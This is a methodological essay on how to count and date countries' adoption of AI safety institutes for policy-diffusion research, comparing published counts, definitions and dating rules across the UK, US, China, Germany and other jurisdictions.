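# Coding rules for what counts as a country adopting an AI safety institute

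## AI safety institutes and how their spread is counted

An AI safety institute is a state-backed body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks. Its central task is evaluation, in which technical staff test what a model can do, especially whether it might help someone mount a cyberattack or make a chemical or biological weapon. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) sorts the institutes' work into research, standards, and cooperation with industry and other governments. The early institutes have no regulatory powers. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the British institute cannot compel a company to hand over a model and relies on developers' goodwill.

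AI safety institutes began in Britain, where the government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023 and renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September. In November, when it hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, it turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The United States announced its own institute the same month, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and Japan followed in February 2024. On 21 May 2024, at a second summit in Seoul, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed to work towards an international network of institutes. The network's members first met in San Francisco that November.

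Several institutes have since changed their names. The British body, a directorate of the UK's science and technology ministry, became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June, and the US government renamed it again in October 2026. A search today for bodies called "AI safety institute" would miss the two oldest cases.

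Araujo and colleagues describe the institutes as one of the first models of AI governance, perhaps the first, that different governments have adopted in similar form. The institutes therefore interest scholars of policy diffusion, who study how one government's adoption of a policy changes the chance that another adopts it. Before these scholars can explain the spread of the institutes, they need a list of adopters with a date for each.

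### What a diffusion dataset contains

A list that tracks the spread of AI safety institutes has four parts. The first is the unit, here the jurisdiction, which means a country or, if the researcher includes it, the European Union. The second is a yes or no for whether each jurisdiction has an institute. The third is an adoption date for each yes, the day the jurisdiction went from having no institute to having one. The fourth is the risk set, the jurisdictions that at a given moment have not yet adopted an institute but could. A coding rule is a written instruction for turning evidence about a jurisdiction into a yes or no and a date.

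A researcher can use these parts to draw a diffusion curve, which plots the cumulative number of adopters against time, and to estimate the hazard, the probability that a jurisdiction adopts in a given period if it has not adopted before. The simplest estimate divides the number of jurisdictions that adopt during the period by the number in the risk set at its start.

This example uses five invented countries, A to E. Country A opens an institute in year 1, B in year 2 and D in year 3, each in the year it announced the plan. Country C announces an institute in year 2 but opens it in year 4. Country E neither announces nor opens one. The table gives the results under two coding rules, one that dates adoption by the announcement and one that dates it by the opening.

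| Year | By announcement: adopters out of risk set | Total so far | By opening: adopters out of risk set | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 5 (20%) | 1 | 1 of 5 (20%) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 of 4 (50%) | 3 | 1 of 4 (25%) | 2 |
| 3 | 1 of 2 (50%) | 4 | 1 of 3 (33%) | 3 |
| 4 | 0 of 1 (0%) | 4 | 1 of 2 (50%) | 4 |

*Own calculation on invented data.*

Both curves end at four adopters, and they differ only in the date assigned to one country. Dating adoption by announcement produces a curve that jumps in year 2 and then flattens, which might suggest that something happened that year, perhaps a summit, to prompt adoption. Dating it by opening produces a straight line, with a hazard that rises every year, as if each new institute made the next one more likely.

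The risk set also matters, although it doesn't change the curve. If the researcher adds ten countries that could have adopted but didn't, the curve by announcement stays the same, but the hazard in year 2 falls from 2 in 4 to 2 in 14, or from 50% to about 14%. For AI safety institutes, the risk set might be the eleven signatories at Seoul or all 193 members of the United Nations, and the data don't determine which to use.

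### Why one adoption might lead to another

A diffusion mechanism is the reason one government's adoption makes another's more likely. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026), a study of the public lists where governments record their own AI systems, names learning, competition, coercion and the construction of shared norms. The last is often called emulation.

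- Learning: a government looks at how a policy has worked elsewhere and adopts it because the results seem good.
- Emulation: a government adopts because those it regards as its peers have done so, and having the policy has come to look like proper conduct. Evidence of results plays little part.
- Competition: a government adopts because its rivals' adoption would otherwise leave it worse off, for instance with less investment or less say over testing standards.
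- Coercion: a stronger state or an international organisation attaches a cost to refusing, such as the loss of aid or of access to a market.

Adoptions that cluster in time are consistent with any of the four mechanisms, so the study of registers treats this as a hint of diffusion but doesn't use it to test for a particular mechanism.

Accounts of AI safety institutes describe diffusion, in which one country's decision to set up an institute influences others. Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, said at the time of the Seoul summit that other nations had "followed this call to arms by establishing their own". Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that ten other countries have set up similar organisations, partly in recognition of the British institute's success and often with British help. They are mostly claiming that these countries learned from Britain, and the strength of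 that claim depends on whether the count of ten is right.

### Published counts

The figure links to a UK government press release, *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*, issued on the day of the Seoul agreement. The signatories were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Excluding the United Kingdom leaves ten, if the European Union counts as a country. The release lists only three of the ten (the United States, Japan and Singapore) as having an institute at that date. The unstated rule appears to be that signing the Seoul agreement counts as having an institute.

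The AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), Stanford University's annual survey of the field, counts the same eleven names differently. It lists two institutes launched in November 2023, in the United States and the United Kingdom, and nine more that governments pledged at Seoul. This treats each signature at Seoul as a pledge to found an institute, which the signed text hardly supports. In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the leaders commend work to create or expand public institutions for AI safety and declare a shared ambition to build a network, but no signatory undertakes to found an institute. Japan had already founded one three months before the Seoul statement. Canada had put one in its budget in April 2024, as the report notes a few pages later.

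The looser reading has some support. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) treats the German decision of June 2026 as fulfilling a commitment in the Seoul statement to support the development of such institutes. But a commitment to support institutes in general is weaker than a plan for a particular one.

In October 2024, Araujo and colleagues counted seven jurisdictions, with the British, American and Japanese institutes in a "first wave" and similar bodies in the European Union, Canada, France and Singapore. They apparently counted bodies by purpose and function rather than name, and on that basis left out a Chinese network in which they saw little government involvement. That rule does not explain why they included Canada but not South Korea, since both countries had announced an institute by May 2024 and opened it in November 2024.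 Iyer (2024), in *From Safety to Innovation*, repeated the figure of seven later in October, but described the jurisdictions as having "some version of" an institute. A few months earlier, Variengien and Martinet (2024), in *AI Safety Institutes*, had counted five, leaving out France and also excluding the European Union's AI Office because its main job is regulation.

*The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, by Kore and Dhawan, has the most explicit scheme. It separates institutes that already work, with leadership and funding in place, from those that a government has only announced, and it counts members of the international network without an institute separately. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) took its count from Kore and Dhawan: five operational institutes, two more that governments had launched, four in development, and two network members with none. This count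 relies on old evidence, because Kore and Dhawan wrote soon after the Paris summit of February 2025. The 2026 report therefore lists Australia as having no institute, although the Australian government announced one in November 2025. It also lists Canada's institute as still in development, which was out of date even in early 2025. In October 2026 the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) recommitted the British institute to cooperation with its Canadian counterpart.

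*What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) lists eleven jurisdictions as having established an AI safety institute. They are the ten initial members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes plus India. The list includes Kenya, which Stanford HAI records as a network member without an institute.

| Jurisdiction | Araujo and colleagues, October 2024 | AI Index, 2025 | Stanford HAI, 2026 | Wählisch, September 2026 | Cavanaugh and Camilleri, November 2026 |
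|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | first wave | launched | operational | established | established |
| United States | first wave | launched | operational | established | set up |
| Japan | first wave | pledged | operational | established | set up |
| Singapore | similar body | pledged | operational | established | set up |
| Canada | similar body | pledged | in development | established | set up |
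| France | similar body | pledged | launched | established | set up |
| European Union | similar body | pledged | – | established | set up |
| South Korea | – | pledged | in development | established | set up |
| Australia | – | pledged | member only | established | set up |
| Germany | – | pledged | in development | decided | set up |
| Italy | – | pledged | – | – | set up |
| India | – | – | launched | established | – |
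| Kenya | – | – | member only | established | – |
| Israel | – | – | operational | – | – |
| Brazil | – | – | in development | – | – |

*Own compilation. A dash means that the publication gives the jurisdiction no status. The last column follows the article's link to the list of signatories.*

Fifteen jurisdictions appear in the table, and only the United Kingdom and the United States have a full institute in every column. Lists with the same total can include different jurisdictions. Wählisch's list has eleven names, as does Cavanaugh and Camilleri's once the United Kingdom is added back, but one includes India and Kenya while the other includes Germany and Italy. Two sources can also list different bodies for the same country. For France, Araujo and colleagues entered an AI Evaluation Center and Stanford HAI entered an organisation called Current AI, while the French government created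 a national institute for AI evaluation and security, INESIA, in January 2025.

By November 2026 the figure of ten was close to correct, since most of the Seoul signatories had founded or designated a body by then. But a researcher who relied on the linked press release would date all ten adoptions to May 2024, and the resulting diffusion curve would wrongly show a large wave of adoption at the Seoul summit.

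### Five ways to date an adoption

Sources agree less on dates than on names, even for Britain, the first adopter. Kore and Dhawan trace the British institute to the taskforce of April 2023. The OECD's policy database entry, *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), lists the institute as established in November 2023.

Germany offers a wider choice of adoption dates. Its government signed the Seoul statement on 21 May 2024, and its National Security Council decided to create an institute on 8 June 2026. In early August, according to Pralle and colleagues, a ministry spokesperson reportedly confirmed that a "nucleus" drawing on two existing agencies was already at work. The formal announcement followed on 31 August. Researchers could defend any of five rules for choosing one date from a history like this.

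- The announcement rule takes the first official public commitment to create a specific institute. For Germany that means 8 June 2026, or 31 August if the coder waits for the formal announcement. The Seoul signature does not qualify, because it named no institute.
- The legal-creation rule takes the statute, decree, decision or order that brings the body into being. This points to 8 June again, although the institute's permanent legal form was still open that summer.
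- The operational rule takes the first evidence that the body works, such as a director in post, staff or a published output. The spokesperson's confirmation would put Germany in early August 2026 at the latest.
- The membership rule takes entry into the international network. Pralle and colleagues describe German membership as an intention, so this rule gives no date yet.
- The functional-equivalence rule takes the moment when any public body first performed the functions of an institute, whatever its name. A coder would have to find out when the two German agencies behind the nucleus first tested advanced models, which may have been well before 2026.

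## Which bodies qualify: name, function and minimum requirements

The five dating rules all assume that the coder has already chosen a body to date, but a government may have several candidates. Britain has a second public programme on the safety of advanced AI, Safeguarded AI, inside a research-funding agency. The American National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had a programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI, which planned to evaluate models and was separate from the US safety institute. Araujo and colleagues mention both programmes but count neither. A coder needs a written definition to make that choice consistently across many countries.

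### Three kinds of definition

Under the simplest definition, a body qualifies if its name contains the words "AI safety institute" or, in a looser version, if its government calls it one. Coders can apply this rule in minutes and will seldom disagree. Four of the seven bodies in the October 2024 list by Araujo and colleagues qualify by name: the British, American, Japanese and Canadian institutes. Singapore's qualifies only under the looser version, because the government gave the role to an existing research centre with another name.

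Governments choose names for their own reasons. A strict name rule would now include Australia's institute but exclude the two oldest, the British and American ones, because both have been renamed.

A condition rule admits only bodies that meet every requirement on a list. In *Social Science Concepts* (2006), the political scientist Gary Goertz describes this structure as a set of necessary conditions that are jointly sufficient. If the coder marks each condition 1 or 0, the body's result is its lowest mark, so a single 0 excludes it.

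Under a score rule, a body qualifies if its total marks reach a threshold. Goertz calls this structure family resemblance because the category's members have overlapping features but no single feature that they all share. One of his examples comes from the sociologist Alexander Hicks, who counted a country as a welfare state if it had at least three of four social-insurance programmes.

Under a score rule, a body qualifies if it performs at least *m* of *n* listed functions, so any two qualifying bodies share at least 2*m* − *n* of them. If that number is negative, they may share none. With nine functions and a threshold of seven, any two have at least five in common. With a threshold of five they might share only one, and with a threshold of four they might share none, which makes it hard to see what has spread from one country to the other.

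In *Concept Misformation in Comparative Politics* (1970), Giovanni Sartori warned that scholars who apply a concept built for a few countries to many more often keep the word but drop its meaning without saying so. Sartori called this conceptual stretching. The remedy is to drop a defining attribute openly and accept that the wider category means less. For example, "government body that tests advanced AI and cannot regulate" covers few cases, and removing "and cannot regulate" makes it cover more. A researcher may use either definition, but not the narrower definition with the wider one's list of countries.

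*Measurement Validity* (2001), by Robert Adcock and David Collier, distinguishes four levels that help to locate disagreements between coders: the background concept (the various meanings people attach to a term), the systematised concept (the definition a researcher chooses), the indicators used as evidence for it, and the scores given to cases. The published counts disagree at more than one of these levels. A source that leaves out the European Union's AI Office because it is mainly a regulator uses a different systematised concept from one that includes it. Stanford HAI's outdated entry for Canada is a wrong score, which changing the definition would not correct.

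### The October 2024 criteria

Araujo and colleagues focused on the British, American and Japanese institutes, and found that they were governmental and technical, worked on the safety of advanced AI, and had no regulatory powers.

Government status matters because it gives an institute legitimacy, money and perhaps access to sensitive information, and because companies that refuse to cooperate with it may fear firmer rules later. Araujo and colleagues use "technical" to mean that specialists do the central work, and they point to the researchers Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving, whom the American and British institutes recruited. The focus on safety excludes a general office for everything a government does about AI. They think an institute without regulatory powers avoids both bureaucracy and political conflict. They treat such powers as "relatively incompatible" with the early model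 but do not rule them out entirely.

These criteria work well as a description but need care as a coding rule. Araujo and colleagues drew them from three institutes, which therefore meet them automatically, so only other bodies can test the criteria. Safeguarded AI meets all four conditions because it is governmental, technical and concerned with the safety of advanced AI, and has no regulatory role. However, the fuller definition given by Araujo and colleagues excludes it, because it describes the institutions as "intended to evaluate" advanced systems as well as contribute to their safety. Evaluation must therefore be a separate condition in the coding rule.

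The coder must decide whether an intention to evaluate is enough. By October 2024, only the British institute had published significant work on concrete evaluations. The American institute had detailed plans and showed some signs of having started. The Japanese institute had announced that it would not do its own research and development, and planned to draw on evaluations made elsewhere. All three qualify if the rule requires only a mandate to evaluate, but the British institute is the only one that qualifies if the rule requires published results.

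Araujo and colleagues nevertheless listed seven jurisdictions, and gave three reasons for including bodies with other names:

- Existing analyses often group these bodies with the named institutes, because their purposes and histories are similar.
- Their own governments sometimes describe them as AI safety institutes.
- They act as institutes on the international stage. Araujo and colleagues expected Singapore's centre and the AI Office to represent their jurisdictions at the network's first meeting.

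A body can qualify for any of these reasons without having tested a model. Relying on existing analyses is the weakest reason, because an early mistake can be copied from one list to the next and look better supported each time. Relying on government descriptions is a loose name rule, and relying on international role comes close to counting network members. A coder could defend any of the three, but they will sometimes give different results, so a codebook has to state which one takes priority.

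The paper avoids the worst of Sartori's problem by using two terms. It calls the three institutes that meet the criteria the "first wave" and all seven institutions "AISI-like". The problem arises if a later researcher copies the seven names and attaches the four criteria to them. The AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act, would then be in a category defined by the absence of regulatory powers.

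### Scoring bodies on nine functions

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research organisation, published a list suitable for a score rule the same month in *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). Its staff reviewed public statements by institutes and officials and identified nine functions, which form the rows of the table below. They found that most network members would concentrate on the first seven and that only the European Union would investigate breaches of regulation.

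CSIS recorded what institutes intended to do. The table uses a stricter test, which requires evidence that the activity took place. It covers the British and American institutes in October 2024 and a Chinese association in June 2025. The association is a coalition of existing organisations, so it has two columns, one for its own work and one that also counts its members' work.

| Function | UK | US | China, association only | China, with members |
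|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical research on safety tools | yes | yes | – | yes |
| 2. Developing and sharing evaluation tools | yes | unclear | – | – |
| 3. Testing AI systems | yes | unclear | – | yes |
| 4. Publishing safety standards and guidelines | unclear | yes | – | – |
| 5. Sharing research and guidelines with the public | yes | yes | – | – |
| 6. Forming consortia of researchers and others | unclear | yes | yes | yes |
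| 7. Promoting guidelines internationally | unclear | yes | unclear | unclear |
| 8. Investigating breaches of regulation | – | – | – | – |
| 9. Encouraging domestic innovation | – | – | unclear | unclear |
| **Clear entries** | **4** | **5** | **1** | **3** |
| **Clear and unclear entries** | **7** | **7** | **3** | **5** |

*Own scoring from the accounts of Araujo and colleagues, CSIS, and Singer and colleagues (introduced below). A dash means that these accounts document no such activity.*

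The British institute's ratings are based on its published tests of models, an open-source testing toolkit called Inspect, and research on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a given setting. The American institute had issued draft guidance on the misuse of advanced models, assembled a consortium of more than 200 organisations, and published a plan for international work on standards. Its testing is rated only "unclear" because the institute had not published an account of that testing by then.

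The list of adopters shrinks as the threshold rises:

| Minimum score | Adopters, clear entries only | Adopters, unclear entries included |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | UK, US, China | UK, US, China |
| 2 or 3 | UK, US, China with members | UK, US, China |
| 4 | UK, US | UK, US, China with members |
| 5 | US | UK, US, China with members |
| 6 or 7 | none | UK, US |
| 8 or 9 | none | none |

*Own calculation from the previous table.*

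Requiring at least five clear entries makes little sense, because it excludes Britain, the one country with a substantial published record of testing, and keeps the United States, whose testing was barely visible. The sum gives a consortium the same weight as a programme of evaluations, so it favours bodies with many functions. By CSIS's reading, the AI Office has the widest set of functions of any network member, so a high enough threshold would favour a regulator over the institutes that gave the category its name.

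How the coder treats unclear evidence also matters a good deal. Raising the threshold from four to five changes the result for at most one country, whether or not unclear entries are counted. At a threshold of six, however, no country qualifies unless unclear entries are counted, in which case both founders of the model do.

One of the mixed structures Goertz allows suits this case better than a pure score. The coder makes a few conditions compulsory and counts the rest. A reasonable minimum has three parts: the body belongs to the state or acts under a documented state mandate; its remit covers advanced, general-purpose AI models; and it tests such models itself or commissions the tests. Research, guidelines and consortia can go into a separate score for how developed an institute is, which does not affect whether it qualifies. Under this rule Britain qualifies in 2024, and the United States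 qualifies once the coder has evidence that testing had begun. Safeguarded AI does not qualify, because funding research is different from testing models.

### China's AI Safety and Development Association

China is the hardest case for any of these rules. The China AI Safety and Development Association launched in February 2025, on the sidelines of the Paris AI summit. It is a different body from the Chinese AI Safety Network, which Araujo and colleagues had excluded the year before, partly because they could not tell whether the network's participants would have done its listed projects anyway.

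*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) gives the most detailed account of the association. The association's representatives have presented it as China's version of an AI safety institute, at a public event and in an English-language opinion article. Its name would fail a strict name rule because it lacks the word "institute", and its Chinese name translates roughly as "China AI development and safety research network". The representatives' description would satisfy a looser rule if the coder accepts a statement from the association's own leaders in place of one from the government.

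Their account gives several reasons to count the association. It concentrates on catastrophic risks from advanced AI, as the earliest institutes did and many later ones do not. It brings together Tsinghua University, the government-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research groups inside the industry ministry. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and Xue Lan, an adviser to China's cabinet. A coder also cannot reject it simply for being a coalition, because Canada, France and India built their institutes out of existing organisations too.

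There are two reasons not to count the association. It does not appear designed to test models. Its main job is to represent China in international discussions, and it also advises the government. Its link to the state is also uncertain. The telephone number and address it gives are at Tsinghua. Singer and colleagues find its leaders credible when they claim official support, but still describe the exact relationship as unclear after dozens of interviews and a survey of hundreds of Chinese-language articles and party documents. A research assistant with much less time will not be able to settle the question, so the codebook needs a default for such cases. The cautious default is to require a decree, a budget line or an official statement that assigns the role.

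The functional-equivalence rule accepts any public body, so it can produce an odder result in which China counts as an adopter, but not because of the association. Several of the association's members, including the Beijing Academy, had already tested models by the time Singer and colleagues wrote. Some of these tests look for outputs that the Chinese government considers harmful to the country's image. Others check whether a model could help a user make dangerous chemicals, which is much closer to what the British institute does. If the coder accepts the second kind of test and is satisfied that a public body carried it out, China counts as an adopter from the date of the first qualifying test, which may be earlier than February 2025.

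A coder cannot combine the members' function with the association's launch date. The association itself does not meet the minimum requirements above. A dataset can still record it as a claimed counterpart, for researchers who want to know how far the idea of an institute has spread. Singer and colleagues interpret the association as an idea about AI safety that changed form when it entered a different political system.

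### Whether adoption can end

Many diffusion studies treat adoption as permanent, so a jurisdiction leaves the risk set once and never returns. Britain and the United States have both changed their institutes enough to make a coder question that assumption. If the coding rules allow exits, the researcher needs a second line showing how many institutes exist at each date, because the cumulative curve cannot fall. A country that exits also returns to the risk set, since it could adopt again.

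Under a strict name rule, Britain exits in February 2025, when its body became the AI Security Institute, but the institute's work gives little reason to record an exit. Observers took the new name as a sign that it would leave aside subjects such as algorithmic bias and freedom of speech. Araujo and colleagues describe its 2024 tests as already covering cyberattacks, chemical and biological knowledge, models acting on their own, and users' attempts to get round safeguards. Most of that is security work in the ordinary sense. The institute has also kept working with its American counterpart, and NIST lists a joint project by the two among its news items.

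The American case is less clear. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), issued on 3 June, announced plans to reform the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST (2025) told its advisory committee that month that the centre would continue to operate within the agency.

Its mandate did change. In 2024 the institute had planned tests for "both near and long-term AI safety challenges". The new centre was to concentrate on what the statement called demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and to look for foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2025). Commentators disagreed about how much this mattered. Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability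 towards innovation, speed and competition with other countries. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed the centre's continued attention to model evaluation and security vulnerabilities, and asked Congress to give it enough resources and authority.

Both readings fit the text, so the result under a mandate rule depends on the rule's wording. If the mandate must cover testing advanced models for dangerous capabilities, the United States still counts as an adopter. If safety must be the body's leading purpose, or if its remit must include risks that nobody has yet demonstrated, there is a fair case for coding the United States as having exited on 3 June 2025. The coder should settle the wording before looking at the American case, because it is easy to write a rule that produces the answer one prefers.

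The second American renaming is simpler to code. The current title, on the agency's official page, is that of NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The page, as it stood on 24 November 2026, gives the centre six tasks:

- develop guidelines and help industry with voluntary standards;
- make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security;
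- assess the capabilities of American and adversary systems, and the state of international competition;
- look for security weaknesses and foreign influence in adversaries' systems, including hidden backdoors;
- coordinate evaluations with other departments and the intelligence agencies;
- represent American interests abroad against regulation that the government considers burdensome.

Much of this repeats the June 2025 mandate, with "AI" replaced by "SI" (super intelligence). The passages on demonstrable risks, foreign influence and serving as industry's main point of contact are almost identical.

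The timing suggests that "super intelligence" reflects a change of vocabulary across the government, although the term's literal meaning might imply a narrower remit that excludes today's models. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the White House unveiled an executive order on "super intelligence" on 29 September 2026. NIST's general page on artificial intelligence, which dates from 2017, is now titled *Super intelligence* (NIST, 2017), and some entries under that heading still refer to AI. A mandate rule should therefore record no exit in October 2026.

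| Event | Strict name rule | Mandate rule | Function rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, February 2025: "Safety" becomes "Security" | exit | no exit | no exit |
| US, June 2025: becomes CAISI | exit | exit only if safety must lead, or if long-term risks must be covered | no exit |
| US, October 2026: becomes CAISSI | no change, already out | no exit | no exit so far |

*Own coding.*

Under the function rule, the United States still counts because CAISI continued testing models. NIST reports that CAISI evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and the centre later assessed GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, released that June.

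Its position has since become less secure. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, described a tiny division that had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The version in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) added that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Yet by 5 December the NIST news list included a draft from the renamed centre, open for comment until 22 February 2027, on how to evaluate uplift (the extra help a model gives someone attempting a task). A draft on methods is evidence that the centre is active, but weaker evidence than a completed test.

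A function rule therefore needs a limit on inactivity. Twelve months without a documented evaluation would be workable, with the exit dated to the end of that period so that a slow year is not counted as a closure. Based on the GLM-5.2 assessment, the United States could not reach that limit before mid-2027. The rule must also state whether it applies to a particular organisation or to the evaluation work, whoever does it. If the evaluators moved to the White House and kept testing there, coders might record an exit under a rule tied to the NIST centre, but not under one that accepts any public body.

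## Dating adoption by announcement, legal creation or operational start

A qualifying body still needs an adoption date, and governments seldom create an institute all at once. Usually a minister promises one, officials find it a host organisation and funding, a director takes charge, specialists arrive, and months later the institute publishes its first test. A law may come at the start, near the end or not at all. Adoption can be dated from the announcement, the legal creation or the start of operations. These dates also measure different things, because an announcement is evidence of intention, a founding law of authority, and staff or published work of capacity.

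### Announcements as evidence of intention

Under the announcement rule, the coder records the date of the earliest official text, such as a budget, press release or leader's speech, in which a government commits itself to a specific institute. The speaker must be able to commit the government, and the text must identify the future body by its name, host or funding. A plan to consult doesn't qualify. India's electronics ministry discussed an institute with companies and universities on 7 October 2024, but the minister did not announce one until 30 January 2025, so the coder records the January date.

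Dating adoption by announcement is practical because governments like to take credit for new institutions. They publish their announcements promptly, so a coder in another country can usually find the exact day. The rule also makes theoretical sense, because if one government influences another, it influences the decision to have an institute, and the announcement normally follows soon after that decision. Later delays may have more to do with recruitment and office space than with foreign influence.

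Canada is easy to date. Justin Trudeau, then prime minister, announced a Canadian institute on 7 April 2024, and the federal budget of 16 April set aside 50 million Canadian dollars for it over five years. The institute opened on 12 November. The rule dates adoption to 7 April, and using the budget instead would make the date only nine days later.

South Korea announced its institute in May 2024, the month it hosted the Seoul summit. The government named the state-funded Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute as host and planned for at least 30 staff and a tentative budget of 10 to 20 billion won a year. Under this rule, South Korea's adoption dates to May 2024 because of this plan, not because the country signed the Seoul statement.

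Australia signed the same statement on 21 May 2024 but had no plan for an institute. Its government announced one on 25 November 2025, to sit within the industry department with A$29.9 million over four years. A coder who treats the signature as the announcement dates Australia's adoption 553 days too early. This also affects the hazard, because it removes Australia from the risk set for a year and a half when its government could still have decided either way.

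Britain's adoption date depends on which announcement counts. In April 2023 the government promised an initial £100 million for a taskforce to help the country build and adopt safe AI, which is a broader task than testing models. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the AI Safety Institute in a speech on 26 October 2023 and launched it on 2 November, the second day of the Bletchley summit. The US Commerce Department announced the American institute on 1 November, the day before the British launch.

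These dates are so close that using different types of event for the two countries can reverse the order of the first two adopters. If the coder uses the launch for Britain and the announcement for the United States, the United States adopts first, by one day. If the coder uses announcements for both, Britain leads by six days, or by more than six months if the taskforce counts. One government could have copied the other in six months but hardly in six days, so the coder has to decide whether the taskforce counts before anyone can say whether Britain influenced the United States.

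Governments may also announce the same institute several times, such as in a speech, in a budget and at the opening, and each press release may read as if the idea were new. Using the first text that meets the conditions settles the date, provided that the coder searches backwards from the best-known announcement.

Announced institutes that never open are harder to code. Coders could count an announcement only if the institute later opens, but this undercounts recent adopters. In October 2024, this rule would have excluded Canada and South Korea, whose institutes opened the following month. The adoption curve would have flattened only because institutes take time to open.

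It is better to record every qualifying announcement immediately and remove it if no institute has opened within a fixed period. Eighteen months is a reasonable limit because the longest delay between a specific announcement and an opening, among the countries discussed here, is Canada's seven months. The limit works only for specific announcements. If signing the Seoul statement counted, Australia would have dropped out of the dataset in November 2025, four days before its government announced an actual institute.

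### Founding laws as evidence of authority

The legal-creation rule looks more rigorous. A statute or decree has an official date, the government cannot easily revise it afterwards, and its text sets out what the new body may do. That text can also affect how companies behave. Pralle and colleagues argue that developers deciding whether to show an institute an unreleased model need to know whether it is a scientific partner or may later become a regulator. A clear legal mandate would help them tell.

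The two oldest institutes have no founding statute. The British institute is part of a ministry, and a British minister can create a directorate without asking Parliament. Even without a statute, the institute has £66 million a year, priority access to computing power, and a more competitive salary structure than the rest of the civil service, according to Pralle and colleagues. A rule that requires a statute would count Britain as a non-adopter, even though the spread of these institutes began there.

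The American institute raises the same problem in a different legal system. The Commerce Department set it up inside NIST without an act of Congress. President Joe Biden had signed an executive order on AI two days before the announcement, but the order gave the department a list of AI safety tasks and did not create the institute. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the institute carried on. A coder who had treated the order as the institute's legal basis would have to record an American exit on that day, more than four months before the government changed the institute's name.

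In October 2024 more than 60 companies, universities and other organisations wrote to the leaders of Congress, asking them to give the US institute a permanent basis in law before the end of the year. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, and Americans for Responsible Innovation organised the letter. Congress had still not passed such a law when the government renamed the institute in June 2025. The letter is useful to a coder as evidence that its signatories believed the institute already existed but lacked a secure legal foundation.

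South Korea's AI safety institute opened on 27 November 2024, about a month before the National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December. The act, a general law on artificial intelligence, allows the science minister to operate an AI safety institute. The government promulgated the act on 21 January 2025, and it came into force on 22 January 2026.

A statutory rule gives three possible adoption dates for South Korea. The earliest is the act's passage, one month after the institute opened, and the latest is its entry into force, almost fourteen months after the opening. None of the three marks the institute's creation, because the institute already had a host, a director and an office when the act gave it a firmer basis. The act also permits the minister to run an institute but does not require one.

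The coder could accept weaker legal instruments, such as a cabinet decision or a ministerial order. This would let the legal-creation rule cover more cases, but governments often don't publish internal orders. When the order is missing, the coder will probably use the press release that reported it. The legal-creation rule then gives the same date as the announcement rule, while appearing to rest on firmer evidence.

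Some governments need a decree to create almost any public body, while others can reorganise a ministry with a memorandum. A difference in legal dates between two countries may therefore reflect their administrative law rather than when they committed to an institute. This is a serious objection to using legal creation as the main rule in a study of diffusion.

A dataset can still usefully record the strongest legal instrument behind each institute (a statute, a published decree or decision, or none) and its date, separately from the adoption date. Researchers could then examine whether institutes with a statute last longer, as the signatories of the American letter seem to have expected.

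### Staff and output as evidence of capacity

Under the other two rules, a government can count as an adopter by announcing or legislating for an institute that never does anything. The operational rule avoids this, but "operational" is ambiguous. A body may have a director but no staff, a budget but no director, or a full team that has yet to test a model. The American institute reached these stages over a year.

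| Evidence | Date for the US institute | Months after the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Director | February 2024 | 3 |
| Consortium of outside organisations | February 2024 | 3 |
| Budget of $10 million | March 2024 | 4 |
| Head of AI safety | April 2024 | 5 |
| Draft guidance on misuse of advanced models | July 2024 | 8 |
| First published evaluation of a model | November 2024 | 12 |

*Own compilation.*

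The evaluation was a joint test with the British institute of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Any of the rows could defensibly mark the start of operations, but each is evidence of something different. The director's appointment shows that someone is responsible. The budget permits spending, but the money may go unspent. Specialist staff are better evidence of capacity, although outsiders may learn of their arrival only from a biography or a report published months later. A completed test is the most direct evidence that the institute performs its central task.

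Dating adoption by the first published test, however, makes the date depend partly on private companies' decisions. Institutes rely on companies' goodwill for access to unreleased models, and Wählisch adds that companies can mention government testing in their own reports without disclosing what the testers found. Two institutes with equally capable staff might receive dates several months apart because one had better relations with a developer, or because one government preferred to keep results confidential.

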